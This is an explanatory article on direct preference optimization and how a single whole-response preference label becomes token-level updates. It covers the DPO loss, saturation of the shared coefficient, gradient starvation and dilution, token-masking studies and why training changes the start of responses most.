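# Which parts of a response preference optimization changes most

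## How one preference between two responses becomes many token updates

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. A person, or another model acting as judge, marks one response as better, and training makes the model favour that response over the other. Developers apply it late, to a model that can already write fluent answers, because many qualities of a good answer are easier to recognise in a comparison than to write down as a rule. The mark covers the whole response, but the model writes one small piece of text, or token, at a time, and training adjusts the probability of every token. A preferred response may include an opening line, a tone of voice and a step of arithmetic, and training can change some of these more than others.

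### Tokens and imitation

A language model handles text as tokens: short words, fragments of longer ones, digits, punctuation marks. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, describe the machinery in its usual two parts. A neural network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, and a matrix turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Write x for the prompt, y for the response and π for the model. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

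π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A model that gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 gives the three-token response a probability of 0.36. For long responses the product becomes tiny, so practitioners work with its logarithm, which is a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each term depends on the tokens before it, so "£8" can be likely after one line of working and unlikely after another. The terms are also linked in training, because one set of parameters produces all of them, and an update aimed at one token usually changes the probabilities of others.

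Before using comparisons, developers normally run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example responses. At every position in an example, training raises the log-probability of the token that comes next. The examples include no worse response for contrast and don't indicate which tokens are essential and which are incidental. A frozen copy of the model after SFT usually serves as the reference model against which preference optimization measures change.

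### From comparisons to rewards

A preference pair includes a worse answer alongside the better one. In this invented example, the prompt says three pens cost £2 and asks what twelve cost. The preferred response reads: "Happy to help! You want the price of twelve pens when three pens cost £2. Twelve pens make four groups of three, and each group costs £2. The answer is £8." The rejected response reads: "12 times 2 is 24. £24."

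To learn from such a pair, a training method needs some assumption about how the quality of two responses leads to a choice between them. Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, a general statistical model of pairwise contests. It gives each response a single score, here called its reward r, and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between the two scores. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one:

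P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises a response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of the theory, point out that this formula assumes that only differences in reward matter and that preferences are transitive, and that real preferences violate both assumptions. For the pens pair, it matters more that the reward is one number for a whole response. The label is evidence that the friendly £8 response has a higher reward than the curt £24 response, but it gives no breakdown of either reward.

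The older way to use these comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a separate reward model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is commonly a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score, usually computed at the last token of the response, and training adjusts it until the preferred responses in the data score above the rejected ones. In the next stage the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this process can push the model into strange text that happens to score well. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, written π₀:

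maximise the average of r(x, y), minus β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over responses that the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise, and swapping the models generally changes its value. Because a response's log-probability is a sum over tokens, the divergence between whole responses also adds up from the divergences between next-token distributions at each step. The setting β controls how strongly the divergence is penalized, so a large β keeps the trained model close to its starting point.

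Reinforcement learning also has to turn a single number into updates for many tokens. In the classical version, the learned reward arrives only at the final token, while the penalty for diverging from the reference model applies at every token (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024, *From r to Q*). The algorithm therefore has to estimate from many sampled responses which earlier tokens led to a good score.

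### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, obtained it by rearranging the objective just given, which has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The ideal model π* is the reference model with every response reweighted according to its reward. Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over all possible responses to the prompt, so computing it is impractical. But the equation also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

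r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of the observed preference in terms of two language models, one of them frozen. DPO puts the model in training in the place of π* and adjusts its parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For one pair, the quantity that matters is the margin:

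m = β × { log [ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − log [ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] }

and the loss, which training tries to lower, is

L = −log σ(m)

Each logarithm inside the braces is a log-ratio. It is positive if training has made that text more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less. A log-ratio multiplied by β is the model's implied reward for the text, up to the constant that cancelled. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so both log-ratios and the margin are zero, and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. Any change that raises the preferred response's log-ratio relative to the rejected response's lowers the loss.

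DPO reduced the resources needed to experiment with preference data, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with it or its variants. According to the same book, reinforcement learning still tends to give better results when developers have the resources for it, and current recipes are long sequences of stages. Tülu 3, whose full recipe is public, used about a million examples for SFT, then about a million preference pairs, then a small run of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The book reports that the preference stage improved the model's skills and also made it much chattier.

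### The same loss, token by token

Since the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so is its log-ratio. Let aₜ be the log-ratio of a single token: its log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference, given the same preceding text. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, write the margin in this form:

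m = β × ( Σₜ aₜ⁺ − Σₜ aₜ⁻ )

Addition can be done in any order, so the tokens can be grouped into segments, each a stretch of a response with one function. The pens responses divide into four segments.

| Segment | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Happy to help! | none |
| Description | You want the price of twelve pens when three pens cost £2. | none |
| Reasoning | Twelve pens make four groups of three, and each group costs £2. | 12 times 2 is 24. |
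| Final answer | The answer is £8. | £24. |

Let Aₛ be the sum of the token log-ratios in segment s. Then

m = β × Σₛ ( Aₛ⁺ − Aₛ⁻ )

where a segment that one response lacks counts as zero on that side. This is bookkeeping and involves no approximation. It works for any division that puts each token in exactly one segment. *2D-DPO* (2024) also starts from a token-level version of the loss, and Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, group tokens by whether they decide the correctness of the output.

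The single label covers seven differences between the two responses in the table. The preferred response greets the reader, restates the problem, uses full sentences, spells out most of its numbers, and has 31 words to the rejected response's 6. It also groups the pens in threes, where the rejected response treats £2 as the price of one pen, and it ends on a different figure. Only the last two differences affect whether the answer is right. The opening and description take up 15 of the 31 words but don't help work out the price.

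Real pairs can be just as loosely matched. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of building pairs from the same 32,000 prompts. When the two responses came from different models, they shared on average about 18% of the distinct tokens in the pair. When a stronger model lightly revised one response to make the other, they shared about 43%. Some of the differences in a pair are irrelevant to the preference, and the researchers argue that these make it hard to work out which parts of a response earned its result, a problem known as credit assignment.

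### The shared coefficient

Training lowers the loss by following its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters alters the loss fastest. The loss depends on the parameters only through the margin, and the slope of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m). The chain rule then gives

∇L = −β σ(−m) × [ Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ⁺ | x, y₁⁺ … yₜ₋₁⁺) − Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ⁻ | x, y₁⁻ … yₜ₋₁⁻) ]

The reference model no longer appears in the brackets because its parameters never change. The brackets contain one term for each token, with a plus sign for tokens of the preferred response and a minus sign for tokens of the rejected one. A single shared coefficient, β σ(−m), multiplies all of these terms, so the updates for "Happy", "four", "groups" and "£8" are all scaled by the same number.

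The shared coefficient shrinks as the model gets better at separating the pair. With β at 0.1, it starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.027 when the margin reaches 1. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important in their original DPO experiments, where a version without it could make the model degenerate. The coefficient is larger for pairs that the model still orders wrongly or barely gets right, but it is the same for every token within a pair. When any part of the response widens the margin, the coefficient shrinks for every other part too.

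Tokens with equal coefficients do not produce equal updates, because the coefficient multiplies each token's own gradient, and those gradients differ greatly in size. *ConfPO* (2025) measured them in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and found a long-tailed distribution, in which a few tokens have far larger gradients than the rest, in both preferred and rejected responses. The measurement used only ten sampled sentences, but the general point does not depend on it. Saini and colleagues also write that "Equal coefficients do not imply equal gradients". Token gradients can also reinforce or oppose one another, since they all act on the same parameters.

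If both responses begin with the same tokens, Fodeh and colleagues show that the terms for those tokens cancel exactly, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, after identical text. Once the responses differ, even an identical comma has different text before it in each response, so its two gradients need not match. In the pens pair, the responses differ from the first token ("Happy" and "12"), so no term is certain to cancel.

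Many of the remaining tokens can be irrelevant to whether a response is correct. Fodeh and colleagues trained models to extract information from text into a rigid machine-readable format, where one can identify exactly which tokens decide correctness. Those tokens made up about 20% of the correct outputs in one dataset and about 13% in another. The rest were brackets, field names and similar parts of the format.

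In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, Saini and colleagues found that 69 distinct tokens account for 55.1% of all response tokens. Most very frequent tokens are common words or punctuation, such as "the", "of" and the comma. To test how much information about the preference these tokens carry, the researchers used a ready-made reward model to rank edited versions of the responses. Its ranking agreed with the human label 67.8% of the time on complete responses, 61.4% with the frequent tokens removed, and 51.7%, close to chance, with only the frequent tokens kept. Removing words also breaks the grammar, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the difference is large. DPO still applies the same coefficient to the frequent tokens as to the rest.

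### Which difference has the model learned?

The loss depends only on the sum of the segments' contributions, so very different contributions can produce the same loss. Suppose two models have trained on the pens pair with β = 0.1. The table gives invented values of Aₛ⁺ − Aₛ⁻, each segment's contribution before multiplication by β.

| Segment | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 5 | 0 |
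| Description | 4 | 1 |
| Reasoning | 1 | 4 |
| Final answer | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

Both models have a margin of 1, have cut the loss from 0.693 to 0.313, and now have the same shared coefficient. The loss on this pair doesn't distinguish them, yet Model A has learned mostly to be welcoming and to restate the question, while Model B has learned mostly to group the pens and to prefer £8 to £24. A segment can even move the wrong way. Fodeh and colleagues show that the margin can rise while a correct token in the preferred response becomes less probable, provided the other terms more than make up for it.

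A preference label compares two whole responses and doesn't mark individual tokens, so we can't determine from the label which differences between the responses a model has learned when its loss falls. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes DPO as assigning reward to the response as a whole and leaving credit for individual tokens implicit.

Implicit credit can still turn out to be correct. If friendliness appears about as often in rejected responses as in preferred ones, its updates should roughly cancel over thousands of pairs, while those for sound arithmetic accumulate. There is some evidence of this from Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, who used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts, with labels only for whole summaries. They then planted two errors in a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary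 from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management one. The trained model's token log-ratios changed mainly at the planted errors. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that DPO can in principle represent any assignment of reward to individual tokens. However, they present the salary example as a qualitative observation and say that the training data determine how close the learned credit comes to the true credit. If friendly responses are nearly always the correct ones too, more pairs of the same sort will not help training distinguish friendliness from correctness. Several newer methods get the missing information from other sources, and *GAW-PO* (2026) describes them as differing mainly in where the token-level signal comes from. One, for example, weights each token by the gap between the probabilities that two contrasting language models give it.

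Model A learned the wrong difference even though the label in the pens pair was correct. Twelve pens do cost £8, and most people would prefer the response that gives that price. Incorrect labels can cause a separate problem. If a careless judge had preferred a warm response that ended in £24, a model could have learned exactly the difference the judge cared about and still become worse at arithmetic. Correcting the labels would fix only this second problem.

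A correct label also doesn't mean that the preferred response was good in itself. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe a model that usually writes answers worth nine out of ten and trains on pairs where an eight beats a six. Imitating the preferred responses would make the model worse, even though every label is correct. They estimate that about 80% of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, came from models weaker than the one they were training.

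A new problem can reveal a difference between Model A and Model B that the loss does not. Suppose six eggs cost £3 and the problem is to find the price of eighteen. Model B should make three groups of six and get £9. Model A's response may well begin with "I'm happy to help", restate the question, and then multiply 18 by 3.

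## What makes one part of a response easier to learn than another

If training tends to produce models like Model A, with its friendly openings and poor arithmetic, the reason must lie in the data, the reference model or the course of training. It may be that greetings are easier to learn than arithmetic, but "easier" has at least five meanings here, and which part of the response is easiest in the pens pair depends on the meaning used.

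### Five senses of learnability

Learnability is how readily training changes a segment or feature in the intended direction. A segment may be easier to learn if it has a large quality gap, the difference in judged quality between its two versions. For example, correcting a wrong price improves a response much more than adding a greeting. A segment with a large gap is more likely to have decided the judge's choice. However, the DPO loss uses only the order of the two responses, not the size of the gap.

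A feature may also be easy to learn because it predicts the label in many pairs. The words "four groups of three" might occur in one pair among thousands, while a friendly opening can occur in pairs on any subject. If the friendly opening is usually in the preferred response, the updates from all those pairs add up. A consistent length or style can work the same way. Correct arithmetic may predict the label even better than friendliness, but no fixed set of words marks it. Updates from different sums reinforce one another only to the extent that the model uses the same internal computations for those sums.

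Training can also change a token's log-probability more easily when the model is uncertain about that token. If the model gives a token probability p, a small increase in the token's score raises its log-probability by 1 − p times as much under the softmax. This factor is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 99% and 0.8 for one with a probability of 20%. An uncertain token in the preferred response also has more room to rise. Its log-ratio can't exceed −log π₀, where π₀ is the probability the reference model gave it. That limit is about 0.1 when π₀ is 90% and 6.9 when π₀ is 0.1%. The log-ratio of a token in the rejected response has no lower limit, because the token's probability can keep falling towards zero.

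Some segments are easier to learn because they contain a large share of the tokens that differ between the two responses. A hundred small gradient terms that point the same way can outweigh a few large ones.

In the remaining sense, a segment is easier to learn if its contribution, Aₛ⁺ − Aₛ⁻, grows faster during training. One can calculate this growth directly from the log-ratios. Quality gap, prediction, uncertainty and share are possible reasons for fast growth.

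The table applies all five to the pens pair. It assumes a reference model that can do the sum and usually starts work without a greeting. The shares are based on the words of both responses combined, and the growth figures are the invented ones for Model A.

| Segment | Quality gap | Predicts the label in other pairs | Model's uncertainty | Share of words | Growth in Model A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
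| Opening | small | often | high at "Happy", then low | 8% | 5 |
| Description | small | often | low, since it mostly repeats the prompt | 32% | 4 |
| Reasoning | large | as a method, but not as wording | high at a few choices, such as "four" | 46% | 1 |
| Final answer | large | as a correct result, but not as "£8" | low after the working | 14% | 0 |

If the quality gap determined how easily a part is learned, the final answer would be among the easiest parts, since a judge would check the price first. If share determined it, the reasoning would be easiest, and if uncertainty did, the word "Happy" would be. But once the working has established four groups at £2 each, a competent model might already give "£8" a 90% probability, so training can raise its log-ratio by only about 0.1. The model made the choice that led to the right price earlier, when it wrote "four groups".

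Even growth in a segment's contribution can be misleading, because the first tokens of the two responses compete for the same probability. Suppose the reference model starts its response with "Happy" 0.1% of the time and with "12" 30% of the time, and training changes these figures to 90% and 3%. The log-ratio of "Happy" rises to 6.8 and that of "12" falls to −2.3. Since "12" belongs to the rejected response's reasoning, the reasoning segment appears to have contributed 2.3, although the model has learned only to open with a greeting.

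### How an easy segment can use up the training signal

A segment that grows quickly affects all the others through the shared coefficient. Divide a pair into an easy part, such as the greeting and the warm phrasing, and a hard part, such as the reasoning. Write E for the easy part's contribution before multiplication by β, and H for the hard part's. The margin is

m = β (E + H)

and the shared coefficient is β σ(−m), as before. With β = 0.1, let the easy part add 30 while H stays at zero. The margin becomes 3 and σ(−m) falls from 0.5 to about 0.047, so the reasoning tokens get under a tenth of their first push, even though the model has learned nothing about the reasoning.

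| Easy part's contribution E | Margin | σ(−margin) | Push on the reasoning, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.269 | 54% |
| 20 | 2 | 0.119 | 24% |
| 30 | 3 | 0.047 | 9% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 1% |

A greeting alone could hardly account for 30. If the reference model gives "Happy to help!" a probability of one in a thousand, the phrase's log-probability can rise by at most 6.9. But in a response of several hundred tokens, a hundred tokens of friendly phrasing could add 30 by gaining 0.3 each, and falling probabilities in the rejected response could add more.

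One alternative is to give each part its own sigmoid:

L = −log σ(βE) − log σ(βH)

The coefficient on the reasoning is now β σ(−βH). It stays at its starting value while H is zero, however large E becomes. When E is 30, this is more than ten times the coefficient under the ordinary loss. However, the second term is justified only if the preferred response has the better reasoning, and a judge labeling whole responses may have chosen a clear answer over one with slightly better reasoning. The new loss also trains the greeting at full strength, and updates to one part can still alter the other through the shared parameters. Some newer methods instead give description and reasoning different weights.

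The reasoning loses less learning than the drop to a tenth suggests, because it also gets updates before the drop is complete. Take a simple model in which each step moves E ten times as far as H, and the gradients don't change in size or direction. When E reaches 30, H has reached 3. With separate sigmoids, H would have reached about 9.9 in the same number of steps, so the easy part has reduced the reasoning's progress by about 70%. Longer training makes up the difference only slowly, because under the ordinary loss, going from a margin of 3 to a margin of 4 takes about 1.6 times as many steps as going from 0 to 3.

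In this model, E is ten times H at every step, with or without saturation. The shared coefficient slows both parts equally, so it can't explain why the easy part is learned faster. The difference must come from a property such as predictiveness, uncertainty or share.

### When other pairs break the pattern

A calculation for one pair can mislead because training uses thousands of pairs, each with its own margin. If neither response in another pair has a greeting, learning to greet barely changes that pair's margin, so training still pushes on the reasoning there with nearly full strength. If only the rejected response has a greeting, learning to greet makes the margin negative, which raises that pair's coefficient above its starting value.

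Suppose exactly one response in every pair has a greeting, and the response with the greeting is preferred in a fraction q of the pairs. A model that has learned only about greetings has a margin of g in the pairs where the response with the greeting is preferred and −g in the others. Its average loss is lowest when σ(g) = q. At that point, the average push on the reasoning across all pairs is 4q(1 − q) times its starting value.

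| How often the greeting is on the preferred side | Best margin from greetings alone | E at β = 0.1 | Average push on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 8.5 | 84% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 22 | 36% |
| 95% | 2.9 | 29 | 19% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 46 | 4% |

So a greeting can bring the margin to 3 and keep it there only if it marks the preferred response about 95% of the time. A feature that is right 70% of the time does little harm. Half of the remaining push on the reasoning comes from pairs in which the rejected response has the greeting, even though these pairs are only a tenth of the data when q is 90%. A modest number of friendly but wrong responses, marked as rejected, could therefore be very useful in a training set.

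The calculation assumes that the model can't memorise individual pairs. A large model may memorise them over several passes through the data, and then even the reversed pairs can reach large margins without the model learning anything about arithmetic.

### Margins in practice

Saturation also depends on how large the margins become before training stops. Saini and colleagues tried β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for their ordinary DPO runs, and chose 0.01. At that setting, a contribution of 30 gives a margin of only 0.3, and the push on the reasoning is still about 85% as strong as it was at first. A margin of 3 would require a contribution of 300. Fodeh and colleagues used a β of 0.5 in the standard version of their method, so a contribution of 6 gives the same margin of 3. However, a small β doesn't guarantee small margins, because it also lets the model move further from its reference.

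Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) provide some indirect evidence about margins in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B models with DPO on HH-RLHF, and checked whether each model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This differs from checking for a positive margin, because a margin measures change from the reference model. If the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is higher by c, the margin must reach βc before the order becomes correct. With β at 0.1 and c at 30, that is a margin of 3.

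In the Pythia run, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs when held-out loss was lowest, which is when a developer would normally stop. Most of those pairs therefore had margins below their own thresholds at that point. This is consistent with modest margins, but the thresholds vary from pair to pair, so the result doesn't show what proportion of pairs exceeded any fixed margin. Most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached their lowest held-out loss at the end of the first of five passes through the data.

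Chen and colleagues also plotted the margins over training, as did Fodeh and colleagues. Both sets of curves are for whole responses, so a total margin of 3 could come from the greeting, the reasoning or both. How often ordinary DPO runs reach severe saturation, and which segments cause it, is still an open question.

### Gradient starvation and dilution

Gradient starvation occurs when features that are easy to learn lower the loss and leave too little gradient for harder ones. The saturation example is a form of it that works through the shared coefficient. Fodeh and colleagues describe a separate problem, gradient dilution, in which tokens that don't affect correctness take up much of the update. Dilution can happen at the first step, while the shared coefficient is still at full strength, whereas starvation develops as training goes on.

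Some of the discussion of starvation concerns only supervised training. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) take the term from a 2021 paper by Pezeshki and colleagues and apply it to SFT. They argue that common phrases and syntax use up the training effort before the model learns the rarer tokens that correct reasoning depends on. Their position paper builds its case from earlier work.

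The argument doesn't carry over directly to DPO, where a gain on "Happy" reduces the coefficient on "four". The SFT loss is a sum of per-token terms with fixed weights, so when a model has learned to write "Happy", the term for "Happy" becomes small but the weight on "four" doesn't change. Starvation in SFT would have to come from something else, such as the shared parameters or a limited number of training steps.

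There is also a disagreement about which tokens have the larger gradients. Shen and colleagues write that the average gradient is much larger for easy tokens than for hard ones. The researchers behind *ConfPO* measured gradients during preference training and found a strong correlation in the other direction: the more probable a token, the smaller its gradient. They explain this with the identity

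‖∇ log π‖ = ‖∇π‖ / π

which has the token's probability in the denominator. Using Shapley values, a method for dividing an effect among its causes, they found that the denominator accounts for much more of the variation than the numerator.

Part of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "easy". Shen and colleagues have frequent tokens in mind, which can account for most of the total update because there are so many of them, even if each occurrence has a small gradient. A frequent pattern can also have large gradients before the model has learned it. But for individual tokens in preference training, the *ConfPO* measurements are more relevant evidence.

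### Which tokens carry the signal

If easy tokens take signal away from the rest, leaving them out of the preference loss should help. *ConfPO* tests this mainly with SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and averages log-probabilities over the length of a response. It keeps a token in the loss only if the model gives it a probability no higher than the average for its response. In one example, the number 22 is split into two tokens, and the first "2" may be uncertain enough to keep while the second is predictable and gets dropped. The method kept about 40% of tokens at the start of training and 45% to 49% by the end.

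A first experiment compared training on all tokens, only the tokens the model was uncertain about, and only those it was confident about. All three models learned to distinguish preferred from rejected responses with high accuracy, measured on the tokens they trained on. The models then answered the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another language model judges the responses. Training only on confident tokens brought little or no improvement and sometimes made the responses worse, while training only on uncertain tokens gave better results than training on all tokens. A model can therefore do well on the preference loss by adjusting predictable tokens, without giving better answers.

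The full comparison used AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's liking for long responses.

| Tokens in the loss | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO, all tokens | 27.1% | 27.0% |
| SimPO, uncertain tokens | 28.9% | 28.3% |
| SimPO, random tokens in the same proportion | 23.3% | 24.0% |
| DPO, all tokens | 18.1% | 25.4% |
| DPO, uncertain tokens | 23.3% | 29.4% |

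The random selection is an important control because it rules out that using fewer tokens is enough. The gains over SimPO are small, however. For instruction-trained models, they were 2.1 points for Mistral and 0.3 for Llama. The uncorrected win rate of the Llama 3 model in the table rose much more, from 25.7% to 32.7%, but its responses also became about 50% longer.

These results support using uncertainty to predict where useful learning happens, but they don't show that starvation is the cause. Removing confident tokens from the loss changes both the shared coefficient and the direction of the update, so a reduction in dilution could produce the same improvement. Uncertain tokens can also be unimportant, like "Happy", which is one of the least predictable words in the pens pair. The uncertain tokens were spread about evenly through the responses, which gives no reason to expect larger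 gradients in openings.

The extraction tasks of Fodeh and colleagues allow a more direct study of dilution because the decisive tokens are known. The source texts were patients' messages and scientific abstracts. The researchers built most rejected outputs by making one realistic error in a correct record, such as replacing a label with another that the model often confused with it. In such a pair, a few tokens account for the entire difference in quality.

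Ordinary DPO worked poorly here. Compared with SFT, it improved the main labelling score on the patient messages in only two of six models, with changes ranging from −5.1 to +3.4 points. The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the accuracy and completeness of the extracted items. The researchers' own method, TAB-PO, improved it in all six models, by 1.3 to 6.6 points. They also found that a visible part of the gradient in DPO and its variants went to brackets, field names and other formatting.

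Besides redirecting the preference signal, TAB-PO adds an SFT-style term that raises the probability of any preferred token below 87%. When the researchers lowered that threshold to 25%, the average score on the patient messages fell by 18.3 points, so the added term is essential. Much of the gain may therefore come from further imitation of correct outputs. A variant that puts extra weight on the decisive tokens is a more direct test of dilution. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this weighting improved all seven scores across the two tasks, but by only 0.1 to 1.5 points. Dilution does seem to occur in this setting, but correcting it directly has a modest effect.

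Free-form answers don't come with a list of decisive tokens, so Saini and colleagues used frequency as a substitute in their September 2026 study. They counted tokens on both sides of 4,000 training pairs and masked every token type that made up more than 0.2% of the total, about 50 types. Masking removed these tokens from the margin but left them in the text, so the model could still use them as context. If k is the part of the margin from the remaining tokens and h the part from frequent ones, masking changes the shared coefficient from β σ(−k − h) to β σ(−k). With k at 1 and h at 2, the coefficient would become nearly six times as large. But frequent words appear on both sides of most pairs, so their contributions may largely cancel and leave h small. Masking would then do little to reduce saturation, and any benefit would have to come from changing the direction of the update.

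Masking frequent tokens raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 50.4% to 53.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 49.7% to 52.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The gains on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, were 1.6 and 1.3 points. But the Llama result depended heavily on the number of token types masked. Masking about 25 gave 48.2% and masking about 100 gave 42.7%, both worse than ordinary DPO. This suggests that frequent tokens don't simply weaken the training signal, because masking half of them should then have brought part of the benefit.

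The main control, which masked 50 random token types and left the win rate at 50.2%, is also weaker than it looks. Most token types are rare, so a random 50 cover very little text. In a separate count, Saini and colleagues needed about 21,000 random types to match the coverage of 52 frequent ones, but they didn't train a model with that larger mask.

Frequency is a rough guide to importance. Saini and colleagues compiled lists of frequent tokens for three model families, and all the lists include digits as well as words such as "the". Leaving out digits might do no harm in a conversation about travel, but in arithmetic it would remove some of the tokens that determine whether the answer is right.

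### Easy and hard pairs

Researchers have also studied which whole pairs are easy to learn. In 2024, Chen and colleagues classed a pair as hard if the reference model strongly favoured the rejected response, since such pairs need the largest margins before their order changes. In the examples they looked through, hard pairs were substantially longer than easy ones, and easy pairs usually had a clearly better preferred response. Their definition partly explains the link with length, because the reference model's preference is a difference between two sums over tokens, and those sums can differ more when the responses are longer.

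In *What Do LLMs Learn First?*, Li, Wang and Zhao (2026) separate two kinds of difficulty in DPO training. Input complexity is how hard the prompt is to understand, and output ambiguity is how hard it is to tell which response is better. They found that skills related to input complexity developed quickly in early training, while those related to output ambiguity developed more gradually. Their method, DECOPO, introduces harder examples at a separate, adjustable pace for each kind of difficulty. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 42.3%, 2.1 points higher than other methods that order examples by difficulty, and it matched the performance of training on the full dataset while using 75% of the examples.

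The slow progress on ambiguous pairs fits the idea that a large quality gap helps learning, at least for whole responses. That idea is harder to apply to segments of a response. The pens pair would probably count as easy on both measures, since the prompt is short and one answer is plainly wrong, but a model could still learn the greeting long before it learned to group the pens.

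## Why training changes the start of a response most

The training loss doesn't show which part of a response a model has learned, so some researchers compare the trained model with its reference model token by token. They find that the two models differ most over the first few tokens and much less later. This could have several causes, and only some of them would mean that training did little to improve the reasoning.

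### Measuring change by token position

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, compared a Llama 3 model that had gone through repeated rounds of DPO with the SFT model it started from. At each position they gave both models the same instruction and the same preceding tokens, and measured the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token:

KLₜ = Σᵥ π(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) × log [ π(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π₀(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

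The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, so KLₜ is the average log-ratio of the next token when the trained model writes it. The researchers estimated it by averaging the log-ratios of 1,000 tokens drawn from the trained model at each position. Across 1,000 instructions, the divergence was high at the start of the response and fell a long way as the response went on. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* when they compared Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral-NeMo models with their DPO-trained versions.

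In the earlier example, training raises the probability of "Happy" as the first word from 0.1% to 90%, which gives a divergence of about 5.9 at that position. "£8" is already 90% likely after correct working, so even a rise to 100% would give a divergence of only 0.1.

Part of the decline therefore occurs because later text is more predictable. Shao and colleagues plotted token probabilities for 1,000 responses and found that they rose with position, reaching about 0.9. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures this with the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. The branching factor usually falls as a response goes on, even in base models, which have had neither SFT nor preference training. When the researchers replaced the text so far with random tokens, it jumped and then began to fall again. A model's predictions narrow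 as it conditions on more of its own text, whatever its training.

Training adds to this pattern. Finished chat models had a branching factor two to five times lower than base models overall, and at the first positions it could drop from 12 to 1.2. However, much of that change can come from SFT. In one public series of models, SFT cut the branching factor on story writing from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO then cut it only to 2.17. We therefore can't measure how much preference optimization contributed by comparing a base model with a finished chat model.

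### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that late training mostly changes the surface of a response is older than these measurements. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, under which a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use with users. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference data. Human judges rated its responses as good as or better than GPT-4's for 43% of prompts, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, for 65%. This shows that imitating a small set of examples can produce competitive responses, but it doesn't show what preference training changes.

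In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence by having a chat model write responses to 1,000 prompts and checking how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. In three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of those were what Lin and colleagues call stylistic tokens, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember". Factual content mostly appeared where the two models agreed, and the models diverged less later in the response.

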